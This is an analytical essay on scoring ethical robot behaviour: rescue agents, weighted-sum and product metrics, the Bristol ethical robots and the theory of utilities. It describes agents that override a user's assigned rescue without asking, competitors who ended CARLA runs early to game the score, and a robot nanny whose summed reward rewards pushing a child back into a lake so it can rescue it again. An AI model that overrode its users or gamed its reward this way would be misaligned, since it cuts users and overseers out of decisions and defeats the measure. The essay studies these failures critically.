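The utilitarian agent's formula adds points for rescuing and carrying victims and subtracts points for deaths, hazard exposure and each unit of time. The agent decides whether to divert by applying the formula to the moment just after the pickup. Picking somebody up adds 50 points, and the detour subtracts far fewer. If the five-cell radius means five moves, and each hazard cell adds one point of exposure, the worst detour in the first condition has four hazardous moves and one ordinary one. The last cell must be safe because the agent does not divert to victims inside hazard zones. This detour loses 25 points for time and four for exposure, or 29 in total. The formula therefore always favours diverting, unless the deadline passes during the detour, and it would do the same if a pickup were worth 30 points or 3,000. In practice, it amounts to a rule to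 pick up anyone within five cells if there is room.

The formula subtracts 100 points for a death, but this rarely protects the assigned victim because the agent's calculation stops when it has Sheila on board. If John dies ten moves later because of the detour, his death is not counted. A utilitarian who looked further ahead would sometimes leave Sheila until later. The agent's poor record on assigned rescues is therefore partly due to its short horizon, and is weak evidence against utilitarianism as a moral theory.

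The four measures show this failure because they cover the whole run. In the first condition, the dutiful agent rescued more victims than the utilitarian agent, never entered a hazard cell and took substantially less time. If everyone left behind counts as dead, the dutiful agent would therefore score higher even on the utilitarian agent's own formula, because it is ahead on every term that still matters at the end of a run.

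### Is the dutiful agent the best?

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues conclude that the dutiful agent achieved the "best overall balance" among their measures in the first condition, and the evidence for this is good. The dutiful agent rescued the most victims on average and had no violations. It completed 0.812 of its assigned rescues against the deontic agent's 0.813, a difference of one scenario in 1,000. It therefore does not dominate the deontic agent, which probably also finishes sooner because it never stops for anyone else. But only someone who cared about almost nothing except the assigned rescue or speed would choose the deontic agent on these results.

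Leaving out time makes it harder to choose between the amoral and dutiful agents. The amoral agent completes every assigned rescue, while the dutiful agent completes 81.1% of them but rescues more people in total. Neither dominates the other, so which one strikes the best balance then depends on how much weight each measure gets.

Suppose a weight w goes to the assigned rescue and the remaining 1 − w to the number of victims rescued, ignoring violations and time for the moment. The two scores are:

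Amoral: w × 1.000 + (1 − w) × 1.000 = 1

Dutiful: w × 0.811 + (1 − w) × 1.540 = 1.540 − 0.729w

The dutiful and amoral agents score equally when w = 0.540 / 0.729, or about 0.74. The dutiful agent scores higher below that weight, and the amoral agent scores higher above it.

At a weight of 0.74, rescuing the assigned victim counts nearly four times as much as rescuing anyone else. The ratio of the two weights is only about three to one, but the assigned victim counts under both measures. She adds w for the completed task and 1 − w for a rescued person, which makes 1, while any other victim adds 0.26. Counting people gives the same ratio. In 1,000 scenarios, the dutiful agent loses 189 assigned victims whom the amoral agent would have saved and saves 729 others whom the amoral agent would have left, or about 3.9 others for each assigned victim lost. The amoral agent comes first only for someone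 who thinks the user's choice of victim outweighs those 3.9 lives.

Few people given that choice would pick the amoral agent if the user had chosen John at random. More people might if John were the only victim no other rescuer could reach, or if a second vehicle were already on its way to the others. The simulation includes neither situation, so its results cannot determine what w should be.

Adding a penalty for violations favours the dutiful agent. Let p be the penalty for each move into a hazard cell and v the amoral agent's average number of such moves per run. The amoral agent now scores 1 − pv, while the dutiful agent's score stays the same. The amoral agent leads only if

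w > (0.540 + pv) / 0.729

| Average penalty per run (pv) | The amoral agent leads if w is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 |
| 0.05 | 0.81 |
| 0.10 | 0.88 |
| 0.15 | 0.95 |
| 0.19 or more | No possible weight |

Even a small penalty would rule out the amoral agent. If it made four hazardous moves per run, a penalty of 0.05 per move would put the dutiful agent first at every weight. At that rate, 20 moves through hazard cells cancel out one assigned rescue. Whether this is too harsh depends on what the hazards do. Hardly any penalty is justified if they only scratch the paint, but 0.05 may be far too low if they can kill the people on board. A weight on execution time would probably favour the amoral agent, because it has only one person to fetch.

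This comparison does not affect the dutiful agent's lead over the utilitarian-deontic agent. The dutiful agent completed more assigned rescues and rescued more people in both conditions, and neither agent committed any violations. The researchers attribute this lead to the dutiful agent's check that the assigned victim is still reachable. That is plausible, but the dutiful agent also stops after one extra rescue, which always leaves a seat for the assigned victim. The utilitarian-deontic agent can fill both seats with other people and then has to drive to the safe haven before fetching anyone else. A sixth design with the one-rescue limit but without the check would show how much each contributes.

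### What the user thinks

None of the four measures covers what the user thinks when the vehicle comes back with Sheila instead of John. The agents override the user's command without first proposing another plan or asking the user, and they do not explain themselves afterwards. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, describes a five-step model of justified disobedience that ends in mediation, where the machine can propose another plan, ask for clarification or, if necessary, override the command.

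Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, built a simulation that does include the user's reaction. A robot receives a series of commands, some of them risky, and can comply, refuse in four different styles, ask for clarification or propose an alternative. After each step, the program updates the simulated user's trust:

new trust = (1 − λ) × old trust + a × safe outcome − b × violation + c × explanation

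Each of the last three terms counts only when its event occurs, and λ sets how quickly trust fades. To estimate the effects, the researchers asked 54 people, mostly young and living in Ukraine, to rate robots in short written scenes. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average trust rating was 2.84 for a robot that carried out an unsafe order, 6.11 for one that refused with empathy and 6.20 for one that refused and offered an alternative.

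Measuring trust separately from safety showed that the robKuzmenko and Shvai trained could differ in how often they caused harm yet have similar levels of trust. They tested four versions with unfamiliar kinds of user and disturbances such as noisier estimates of risk. The version that caused harm least often, on 8.3% of risky commands, also had the highest trust, at 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1. The version that caused harm most often, on 11.4%, had almost as much trust, at 0.56.

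The trust figures need as much care as the count of violations. The equation raises trust after an explanation, so a finding that explanations sustain trust partly follows from the equation itself. The best level of trust is also unclear. Kuzmenko and Shvai penalise trust that strays too far from a "balanced" level of about 0.70, yet they present higher trust as better in their results, where all four versions score between 0.94 and 0.99 with familiar users. The balanced level is the average of the participants' ratings, including their low ratings of robots that obeyed unsafe orders. Leaving those robots out would raise it to about 0.86 without changing how much trust a robot deserves.

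## How several measures become one utility

Kuzmenko and Shvai publish safety and trust in separate columns. Other benchmarks combine their measures into one score and rank robots by it. They add the measures, multiply them or divide one by another, and this choice affects which robot ranks first and how far a single collision lowers a robot's score.

### Weighted sums

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *TongSIM*, present a simulation platform with homes, shops and a small city. In one of its tests, a four-legged robot has to cross an intersection where 30 people are walking about at random. The total score is

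Total = 100 × (0.2 × efficiency + 0.2 × success + 0.3 × safety + 0.3 × social norms)

Efficiency ranges from 0, when the robot uses the whole time limit, to 1, when it crosses as fast as possible. Success is the share of runs completed. Safety is 1 for no collisions, 0.5 for one to three and 0 for more than three. The social norms score falls as the robot spends more time in people's personal space.

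| Who steered the robot | Efficiency | Success | Safety | Social norms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person with a keyboard | 0.89 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 92.7 |
| MPPI, which samples many possible movements | 0.73 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 43.1 |
| DWA, the method from the corridor study | 0.42 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 10.4 |

The person beat MPPI on all four measures and MPPI beat DWA on all four, so any positive weights would give this ranking.

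The totals are harder to interpret. DWA finished only one run in ten, but 8.4 of its 10.4 points come from efficiency. If each failed run had counted as taking the full time limit, DWA's efficiency would have been at most 0.1 and its total at most 4. The average must therefore leave out the failed runs or time them differently.

A parked robot would score 60 points, well ahead of MPPI, if people walked around it at a distance. It would get nothing for efficiency or success but full marks for safety and social norms. This is an extreme case of compensation, in which high scores on some measures make up for not doing the task at all.

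Safety has a weight of 0.3 and efficiency 0.2, but a fast robot that has three collisions can still outscore a slow one that has none. The first collision in a run lowers the score by 15 points, the fourth lowers it by another 15, and the others have no effect. The fastest crossing earns 20 points more than the slowest. If two robots are equal on success and social norms, one with the fastest crossing and three collisions gets 35 points for speed and safety combined, while one with the slowest crossing and no collisions gets 30.

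### The effect of a third robot

Adding measures with different units requires a common scale. Sun and colleagues use bounds they fixed in advance. Researchers can also rescale each measure to the range they observed, so the best robot in the comparison gets 1 and the worst gets 0. With observed ranges, the ranking of two robots can depend on a third.

Suppose robot A succeeds in 90% of its runs with 2 violations, and robot B succeeds in 80% with 1. The researchers leave success as it is, rescale violations using their observed range, and add the two measures with equal weights.

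| Robot | Success | Violations | Score when only A and B compete | Score when C joins with 12 violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 2 | 0.9 + 0 = 0.9 | 0.9 + 10/11 = 1.809 |
| B | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 + 1 = 1.8 | 0.8 + 1 = 1.8 |

B wins easily at first, but A wins once C joins, even though A and B behaved the same as before. C comes last, since it gets 0 for violations and at most 1 for success. Its only effect is to stretch the scale for violations. One violation used to lower a robot's score by as much as the difference between never succeeding and always succeeding, and now it lowers the score by an eleventh of that. The order changes as soon as C has more than 11 violations, so the manufacturer of A could win by also entering a robot with many violations.

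Fixed bounds prevent this, but choosing them is another way of choosing the weights. If the scale for violations runs from 0 to 5, each violation lowers the utility by 0.2, and B scores higher than A, 1.6 to 1.5. If it runs from 0 to 20, each violation lowers the utility by 0.05, and A scores higher than B, 1.8 to 1.75. Readers therefore need both the bounds and the weights to know how much a violation counts. The utilitarian rescue agent's formula shows its trade-offs more clearly, because it assigns points directly to people and units of time.

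### Ratios

A robot can avoid collisions by doing very little. Abdalwhab, Beltrame and St-Onge (2026), in *Learning Multi-Agent Task Assignment and Navigation in the Factory*, dealt with this by relating collisions to the work done. They simulated two robots that collect finished parts from two machines and take them to a drop-off area. Their safety score is

safety score = 1 / (1 + collisions / (parts collected + parts delivered))

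This equals the number of parts handled divided by the sum of parts handled and collisions, where a part counts once when a robot collects it and again when a robot delivers it. The table gives averages per episode for three learning methods, including FMAPPO, the researchers' new method.

| Method | Collected | Delivered | Collisions | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 2.50 | 1.62 | 2.06 | 0.67 |
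| SMAPPO | 3.33 | 2.77 | 1.99 | 0.75 |
| FMAPPO | 3.71 | 3.34 | 1.69 | 0.81 |

SMAPPO had only about 3% fewer collisions than MAPPO but a much higher safety score. Nearly all of the difference comes from productivity. If SMAPPO had had MAPPO's 2.06 collisions but kept its own output, it would still have scored 0.75. About half of FMAPPO's further gain comes from fewer collisions and half from more parts.

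This is a sensible way to measure damage to equipment. A manager who needs 1,000 parts wants as few collisions as possible per part, and the simulated factory had no people who could be hurt. The program counts a collision whenever the circle around a robot overlaps the circle around another object or the edge of the arena, so not every collision is a physical contact.

The ratio would be a poor measure of safety in a care home. A robot that did ten times as many errands could bump into ten times as many residents without lowering its score. A robot that delivered a single part without a collision would also score a perfect 1, higher than one that handled seven parts and had one collision.

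Abdalwhab and colleagues also report the raw counts, so readers can work this out. In their tests with physical robots, they measured the distance between the robots instead of collisions, because real robots should not collide at all.

### Products

Multiplication can stop a robot from making up for idleness with a clean record. The best-known case comes from CARLA, a driving simulator with a public leaderboard. According to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the score for a route is

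driving score = percentage of route completed × penalty factor

penalty factor = 1 / (1 + sum of coefficient × number of infractions)

The coefficient is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for hitting a vehicle, 0.6 for hitting a static object, 0.4 for running a red light or failing to yield to an emergency vehicle, and 0.25 for running a stop sign. There are further penalties for driving too slowly and for getting stuck, and a car that stays parked scores 0 even if it is safe.

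A car that completes the route but hits one pedestrian scores 50, the same as a car that drives half the route without an incident. Hitting a second pedestrian lowers the score to 33 and a third to 25, so each collision lowers it by less than the one before. Hitting a pedestrian also lowers the score by less if the car was already driving badly. An otherwise faultless car loses 50 points for it, while a car that has run three red lights loses only 14. In a weighted sum, each pedestrian hit would lower the score by the same amount.

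The earlier formula had a worse problem. It multiplied the score by a fixed factor for every infraction. *LangProp* (2024) lists these factors, which include 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.7 for running a red light. The two formulas give nearly the same result for a single infraction, but they diverge when infractions accumulate, such as when a car runs one red light in every tenth of the route.

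| Route completed | Red lights run | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 7.0 | 7.1 |
| 30% | 3 | 10.3 | 13.6 |
| 50% | 5 | 8.4 | 16.7 |
| 100% | 10 | 2.8 | 20.0 |

Under the old formula, this car scores highest if it stops after 30% of the route. CARLA reports that competitors learned to end the simulation partway through, and that it changed the formula in March 2025 to remove the advantage of doing so. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports a highest score of 6.8 out of 100 under the previous version. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) addresses the same problem by using a normalised score on long routes.

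The new formula removes the reward for stopping when infractions come at a steady rate, but it can still reward taking risks with people. Suppose a car has driven 90% of a route without an infraction and has a probability p of hitting a pedestrian on the final stretch. Stopping gives 90 points. Driving on gives 100 points if the car misses the pedestrian and 50 if it hits them, or 100 − 50p on average. If we ignore the smaller penalties, driving on scores higher on average whenever p is below 0.2, even at a one-in-six chance of hitting somebody, which few people would accept to finish the last tenth of a drive.

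### The compromise that no weighting picks

Products also treat compromises differently than weighted sums do. Suppose a care robot can follow one of three policies. The first helps ten residents downstairs and none upstairs, the second helps four on each floor, and the third helps none downstairs and ten upstairs. Their scores are (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10), and none dominates another.

With a weight of w for downstairs and 1 − w for upstairs, the policies score 10w, 4 and 10 − 10w. The first and third scores always add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more, and the middle policy never wins. It has the same problem as robot D in the earlier care-home example. A researcher could try a thousand weightings without discovering that a balanced policy existed.

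If only the long-run average matters, there is a good argument that the middle policy deserves to lose. A robot that tossed a coin each morning to decide which floor to help would help five residents per floor on average, more than the middle policy's four. But on any given day, everyone on one of the floors would go without help, and the residents may care about that more than the average.

Multiplying the two numbers gives 0, 16 and 0, so the balanced policy wins, whereas it can never win here under a weighted sum. However, it would also win on the product if it helped only one resident on each floor, which means helping two people instead of ten.

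### Counting rescues in Bristol

The Bristol consequence engines use a weighted sum as a decision rule. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes an experiment with one of these engines on physical e-puck robots. One robot had to reach a target without falling into a hole. One or two others stood in for humans and moved towards the hole. The first robot could save a "human" by getting in its way, because the "humans" steered around obstacles.

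Only the robot's predictions were simulated, inside the engine. The weighted sum for each option had four terms: how close the robot would get to its goal, whether it would be in danger, whether a "human" would be in danger, and how close the robot would get to the "humans". The robot took the option with the highest sum.

The researchers counted rescues. With one "human", the robot succeeded every time. With two, it rescued at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%, so it rescued exactly one in about 49% and neither in about 42%. The average is 0.67 rescues per run, but a robot that saved one "human" in two-thirds of runs and never saved both would have the same average. The 58% and 9% figures are therefore more informative than the average, even though all three describe the same measure.

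A count of rescues can't distinguish bad decisions from hopeless situations. Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the experiment as a simulation on a five-by-five grid and used a program to check every possible course of events. They could not prove that no "human" would ever fall into the hole, because it sometimes lay between the robot and a "human". They did prove that a "human" never fell in if the robot had detected that they were in danger and could safely reach them. The layout helped, because the robot never had to choose between two "humans" it could reach.

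The Bristol team originally described the robot's rule as a priority, under which the robot takes the safest option for the human whenever the options differ in safety. They then chose weights for the sum that produced the same behaviour. For example, if progress towards the goal can add at most 1 point and danger to a human subtracts 10, progress can never make up for the danger. A weighted sum does not allow compensation in practice if the other terms can never add up to more than the penalty.

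### One changed line of code

*The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* reports the later Bristol experiment with the robot that turns aggressive when its score changes sign. The experiment used two humanoid Nao robots, one of which played a human. The "human" walked towards one of two buttons without knowing which was correct, but the assistant robot knew. About once a second, the assistant considered five options: doing nothing, walking to either button or pointing to either button.

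For each option, the assistant calculated one value for the human and one for itself. Each value was near 0 for ending up at the wrong button and near 1 for ending up more than half a metre from it. A single line of code combined the two values into the option's desirability.

| Version | Desirability of an option | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The human's value | Points to the correct button if the human is heading for the wrong one |
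| Egoistic | The robot's own value | Walks to the correct button itself and ignores the human |
| Aggressive | The human's value with a minus sign | Points to the wrong button if the human is heading for the correct one |

In Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018), Winfield wrote that he was no longer sure the benefits of ethical robots outweighed the risks. He worried about dishonest manufacturers, users who change the settings and, above all, hackers who might reverse the ethics of a whole fleet of cars.

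The experiment is good evidence that a robot able to predict what helps a person can also predict what harms her. It is weak evidence against combining values into one number, because each of the three versions uses only one party's value and ignores the other's. Keeping the criteria separate would not have protected the robot either, since a hacker could corrupt the rule "take the option that is safest for the human" by changing one word.

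### Pushing a child into a lake

The formulas so far combine different measures, but a robot that acts for a long time also has to combine values from different moments. Yun, Oren and Croitoru (2022), in *Utility Functions for Human/Robot Interaction*, show how this can go wrong with a robot nanny that gets −0.2 when a child is in a lake and +0.5 when the child has been rescued. If the robot adds up these values, it has a reason to push the child back in so that it can rescue the child again.

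Averaging the values removes the reward for the second rescue but doesn't penalise the push, so Yun and colleagues also try a formula based on blame. The table gives their results for both methods and the totals calculated from their values.

| What happens | Total | Average | Blame formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| The child is in the lake and nobody helps | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| The robot rescues the child | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0 |
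| The robot rescues the child, pushes it back in and rescues it again | 0.6 | 0.15 | −0.1 |

The blame formula penalises the push but does not reward the rescue, so a robot that leaves the child in the water scores as well as one that saves it. The average has the opposite weakness. The two numbers together can distinguish all three cases, which neither can do alone.

### Training on one reward and reporting four results

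The disobedience benchmark of Kuzmenko and Shvai uses a single number for training and several for evaluation. At each step, the robot's reward is a weighted sum of ten terms. The robot gains points for progress on the task, refusing a risky command, explaining itself, using an empathic or constructive style, and proposing an alternative. It loses points for safety violations, blame, refusals, requests for clarification, and trust that deviates from the balanced level. Safety has the largest weight, followed by the task and then the individual social terms.

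This order does not guarantee that safety has the most influence on the total, as the results for some simple rules and one trained robot show.

| Decision rule | Average reward | Unsafe compliance | Refusals per episode | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obey every command | −105.0 | 70.2% | 0 | 0.16 |
| Refuse above a fixed level of risk | −65.2 | 25.8% | 10.6 | 0.26 |
| Adapt the threshold and style to the user's mood and trust | −55.3 | 25.9% | 10.7 | 0.42 |
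| Follow a model fitted to people's ratings | −53.5 | 24.9% | 10.8 | 0.52 |
| Trained robot | −44.1 | 0.5% | 19.2 | 0.98 |

Adapting to the user raised the reward by 9.9 points without making the robot any safer. Going from the fitted model to the trained robot raised it by 9.4 points and almost eliminated unsafe compliance. Judged by reward alone, the two improvements seem about equally important. The gains are probably similar because the robot can earn the small social bonuses with every refusal, so they add up, while the trained robot also loses reward by refusing nearly twice as often.

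Kuzmenko and Shvai then compared four ways of training the robot. The first is a standard learning method, the second adds a memory of earlier steps, the third blocks the robot from obeying high-risk commands, and the fourth limits violations during training. Each cell in the table shows the result for familiar kinds of user, followed by the result for unfamiliar users and other disturbances. Refusal accuracy is 1 if the robot refuses exactly when it should.

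| Version | Unsafe compliance | Refusals per episode | Refusal accuracy | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.7% / 9.9% | 14.2 / 27.9 | 0.81 / 0.69 | 0.94 / 0.46 |
| With memory | 1.9% / 11.4% | 16.6 / 25.5 | 0.79 / 0.63 | 0.97 / 0.56 |
| High-risk commands blocked | 1.3% / 8.3% | 15.6 / 31.2 | 0.79 / 0.71 | 0.99 / 0.58 |
| Violation budget | 1.5% / 8.9% | 16.9 / 30.1 | 0.77 / 0.70 | 0.97 / 0.46 |

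With unfamiliar users, the last two versions are nearly equal on safety, refusals and accuracy, and differ clearly only on trust. These results support Kuzmenko and Shvai's conclusion that safety and trust are "only loosely coupled".

Readers can also use the columns to correct the researchers' summary. Kuzmenko and Shvai describe the version with blocked commands as "moderately safe but more acceptable", although it had the lowest rate of unsafe compliance in both conditions. They say the violation budget sacrifices trust, but trust is just as low in the standard version, which has no such budget.

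A higher number of refusals is not always better or worse, since refusing a dangerous order is right and refusing a harmless one is a nuisance. Anyone including it in a total would first have to decide whether to add or subtract it. Unsafe compliance counts only risky orders that the robot obeyed and that then caused a violation. The chance of a violation depends on the simulated user, and some disturbances set it as low as 0.10 or as high as 0.95. Comparing the four versions with one another is therefore safer than comparing the two conditions.

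Finally, Kuzmenko and Shvai retrained the standard version without the trust penalty. With unfamiliar users, trust rose from 0.46 to 0.54, closer to the balanced level of about 0.70, and unsafe compliance fell from 9.9% to 8.4%. These differences may be partly noise, since the averages cover only five training runs. But the penalty did not appear to improve the robot's trust, and the researchers conclude that it is optional. They could check this only because they measured trust separately from the reward.

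## Whether ethical values fit on one scale

A utility needs exchange rates between values, such as the number of completed errands that make up for one bump. Some philosophers deny that moral values have exchange rates. Their argument applies to robots if some of the values at stake, such as privacy and safety, are incommensurable and a utility has to measure them on a common scale. In that case, a utility misrepresents these values whatever weights the researchers choose.

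Philosophers use the word "incommensurable" for many loosely related ideas (Chang 2013, *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*). This section uses the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, in which two options are incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good.

### A camera in every bedroom

Suppose the manager of a care home is comparing two robots. Robot M watches residents through a camera in every bedroom. Robot N has no cameras. While making its rounds, it finds residents who have fallen, on average 20 minutes later than M would. The manager thinks it over and judges that neither robot is better.

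M and N are not equally good. Suppose the maker of M speeds it up, so that it now finds people 21 minutes sooner than N. This improved robot, M+, is better than M, so if M and N were equally good, M+ would also be better than N. But the manager is as torn between M+ and N as she was between M and N.

Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. In Joseph Raz's version, a career as a lawyer doesn't seem better than one as a clarinettist, even when the legal career is slightly improved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies. One is that M or N may really be better, and the manager would see which if she knew more. That is plausible if she hasn't asked the residents how much they mind the cameras, but she could ask all of them and still be torn.

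Another reply is that "better" is vague, as "bald" is. Perhaps any delay from 10 to 30 minutes is a reasonable exchange for a private bedroom. It is then indeterminate whether M is better than N, and one extra minute doesn't change that. But a robot 31 minutes faster would clearly be better. Ruth Chang replies instead that the two are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. Her example is Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither was more creative than the other, but it would be odd to call them exactly equal.

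Only the first of these replies allows for one correct number. A utility must rank M first, rank N first, or score them exactly equal, in which case a one-minute improvement would break the tie. If the value of privacy in minutes is vague, a utility that sets it at 17 minutes is more precise than the manager's values are. A set of utilities that put it anywhere from 10 to 30 minutes would describe those values better.

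### What choices reveal

Defenders of a single utility reply that people routinely trade such values off. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) gives two examples from government. The US Environmental Protection Agency uses the "value of a statistical life", which it bases on what people will pay to avoid a risk. If people would pay $50 on average to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, the value is $5 million. Britain's National Health Service counts years of life gained or lost and weights each by its quality.

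These examples show that institutions can use a common scale, but not that the scale is right. How much people will pay depends partly on how much money they have, so residents of an expensive care home would seem to value their lives more than residents of a cheap one do.

A single choice also reveals only a limit on someone's exchange rate. In the earlier example of three care robots, a manager who buys robot A instead of B shows that one bump matters less to her than two completed tasks. Her rate could be 1.9 tasks per bump, or 0.1. If she buys B the following year, no single rate fits both choices. She may have changed her mind, or she may never have had a precise rate.

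Raz's deeper objection is that refusing to compare companionship with money is part of what it means to be a companion. Many people would be indignant if someone offered them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. A resident who is offered a discount for letting the robot film her in the bath might react similarly, and her refusal would be poor evidence that she would accept a larger discount. Chang objects that this makes incommensurability depend on social conventions. She also points out, against a related argument by Elizabeth Anderson, that people sometimes have to compare goods they would rather not compare.

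A care home that has to buy a robot is in this position, but it can choose without a common scale. On one account of rational choice, a choice is justified if no alternative is better. On that account, the manager can justify buying either M or N, and the researchers can tell her so.

### One broken promise or two

The second argument for separate measures is that a single utility would be unfair to some robots. On this view, every utility presupposes a moral theory, so scoring a utilitarian robot and a duty-bound robot by the same utility means judging at least one of them by a theory its designers rejected. In the rescue study, for example, the utilitarian agent's formula has no term for the assigned victim, so it would be an unfair test of an agent whose duty is to rescue that victim.

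The usual reply is that philosophers can restate most moral theories as instructions to maximise something. They call this consequentialising. If a theory forbids lying, they rank outcomes in which the agent has lied below otherwise similar ones in which it hasn't.

Duties that bind each agent separately are a good test of this reply. Suppose robot R has promised to take a resident to the phone at three o'clock. Robots S and T have each made a promise too, but they are stuck behind a door. R can either keep its promise or free the other two in time to keep theirs. Many people think R should keep its word, even though more promises are then broken in total. A utility gives this result if each robot loses 3 points for breaking its own promise and 1 point for each promise another robot breaks.

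| What R does | Promises broken by R | Promises broken in total | R's utility | S's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its promise | 0 | 2 | −2 | −4 |
| Frees S and T | 1 | 1 | −3 | −1 |

R's utility now gives the dutiful answer, so a utility can represent the duty. But S's utility ranks the same two outcomes in the opposite order, so researchers who want one score for the episode have to decide whose utility to use. If they count all broken promises equally, they get the utilitarian answer again.

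The weight of 3 causes another problem, because R would break its own promise if doing so stopped four other robots from breaking theirs. If R must not break its promise no matter how many other robots would break theirs, no fixed weight works in every case. And if R must not break one promise today to avoid breaking two tomorrow, its utility also has to depend on when a promise is broken.

Some moral views can't be consequentialised. In *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi concentration camp forces a mother to choose which of her two children will live. The view that she does wrong whatever she chooses can't be expressed as maximising, because at least one of her options always ranks highest, and maximising would count that option as right.

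Consequentialising therefore shows that a utility needn't be utilitarian, but it doesn't provide a fair way to compare robots. Scoring each robot by its own theory would give a perfect score even to the aggressive robot from Bristol. Reporting the two counts of broken promises separately is fairer, since utilitarians and believers in duty can each find the number they care about. This still isn't completely neutral, because someone had to decide that promises matter.

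Including several theories in one formula doesn't make it neutral either. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) describes a driving program whose reward gives a weight of 0.3 to basic safety and 0.7 to a model of people's preferences. Researchers can also switch on a "utilitarian" penalty for each pedestrian hit. But utilitarians believe that only total welfare matters, so a formula that treats welfare as one term among several is a different theory.

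### Utilities that depend on more than the outcome

Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, think that the problem lies in scoring only outcomes. Suppose two simulated episodes both end with a resident in bed with a bruised arm. In one she slipped, and in the other the robot gripped her too hard. A utility that depends only on this final state has to score the episodes equally. Aliman and Kester would replace it with

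Uₓ(s, a, s′)

where s is the state before the action, a is the action, s′ is the state afterwards and x is the person judging. They would also let the function vary over time.

Aliman and Kester support this with a psychological theory called dyadic morality, which holds that people judge an act to be more immoral the more they see it as an intentional agent damaging a vulnerable victim. The agent, the act and the victim therefore all affect the judgement, as do the observer's culture and feelings. They argue that a utility without this information will sometimes violate people's moral intuitions, and that an attacker could look for the cases where it does.

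This richer utility can distinguish the two bruises and represent R's duty to keep its promise. But it gives each observer x a separate number for the same episode. Aliman and Kester propose to combine these numbers across society and update the result regularly, much as elections do. Combining them again requires weights, this time between people. A function that accurately reproduces people's moral reactions would also reproduce their prejudices, which is a good reason not to treat it as a measure of how ethical a robot is.

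### What the utility axioms require

The main argument for a single utility doesn't assume that all values are alike. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet a few conditions acts as if maximising the average of one number. The theorem is about lotteries, meaning options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities. A robot in a randomised simulation is such an option. The conditions are:

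- **Completeness:** of any two lotteries, you prefer one or are indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer A to C.
- **Continuity:** if you prefer A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence:** if you prefer A to B, you also prefer a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C with the same probabilities.

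If your preferences meet these conditions, there is a utility u such that you always prefer the lottery with the higher average utility:

average utility = p₁ × u(outcome 1) + p₂ × u(outcome 2) + ...

The preferences determine u completely except for its zero point and its unit, which are as arbitrary as those of Celsius and Fahrenheit.

Suppose a manager assigns a utility of 1 to a day when the robot does all its errands and 0 to a day when it kills a resident. She is indifferent between leaving the robot parked and running it with a one-in-a-million risk of a death. A day with the robot parked then has a utility of 0.999999. A day's errands add 0.000001 to this, so one death cancels out the benefit of about a million days of errands.

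Under the theorem, her utility need not be a weighted sum of errands and bumps, since the tenth bump may matter more to her than the first. The utility only summarises which risks she would accept, so she has to know that already and can't use the theorem to work out what her preferences should be.

Suppose another manager won't accept any added risk of death for any amount of task success. He prefers completed errands to a parked robot if the risk is the same, and prefers either to a death. But he prefers the parked robot to any gamble between completed errands and a death, however small the chance of death. No such gamble is exactly as good to him as the parked robot, so his preferences violate continuity and a utility can't represent them. On the same scale, where a death scores 0 and completed errands score 1, the parked robot would have to score more than every such gamble, including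 those that score 0.999999 and 0.999999999. It would therefore have to score at least 1, but it would also have to score less than 1 because he prefers completed errands.

The manager can still be consistent. In 1954 Melvin Hausner showed that preferences can satisfy the other conditions without continuity. A list of numbers then represents them, with later numbers counting only when the earlier ones tie. In practice, though, this manager would leave every robot parked, because any robot that moves among frail people has some chance of killing one of them.

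The manager who is torn between M and N violates completeness instead. Defenders of completeness warn that a series of trades can leave people like her worse off. She might swap M+ for N and then N for M, leaving her with a slower robot than she started with, and then pay to get M+ back. John Broome replies that such a loss isn't necessarily irrational if she has repudiated her earlier choice. In any case, the warning applies to people who trade robots, so it gives researchers no reason to publish a complete ranking.

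If a person's preferences are incomplete, a set of utilities can represent them in place of a single one. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in 2004 that, under suitable versions of the other conditions, such a person prefers one lottery to another only when every utility in the set ranks it at least as high. This fits the vagueness reply, with one utility for each reasonable value of privacy between 10 and 30 minutes.

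Using a set of utilities also helps with a puzzle by Caspar Hare. Suppose two kinds of scenario are equally common. Robot X uses its cameras in the first kind and not in the second, while robot Y does the reverse. X is also slightly faster in both. X is not better than Y in either kind of scenario, because one robot has its cameras on and the other has them off. Yet both use their cameras half the time, and X is faster. Hare would choose X, and X has the higher average under every utility in the set. Researchers who compared the robots only scenario by scenario would miss this.

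### Adding up people

John Harsanyi extended the argument from one person to many in 1955. Suppose each resident's preferences meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, and so do those of the person evaluating the robot. Suppose also that whenever all the residents are indifferent between two options, the evaluator is too. Harsanyi proved that the evaluator's utility must then be a weighted sum of the residents' utilities:

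U = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + ... + aₙuₙ

If the evaluator also prefers any option that is better for somebody and worse for nobody, all the weights are positive.

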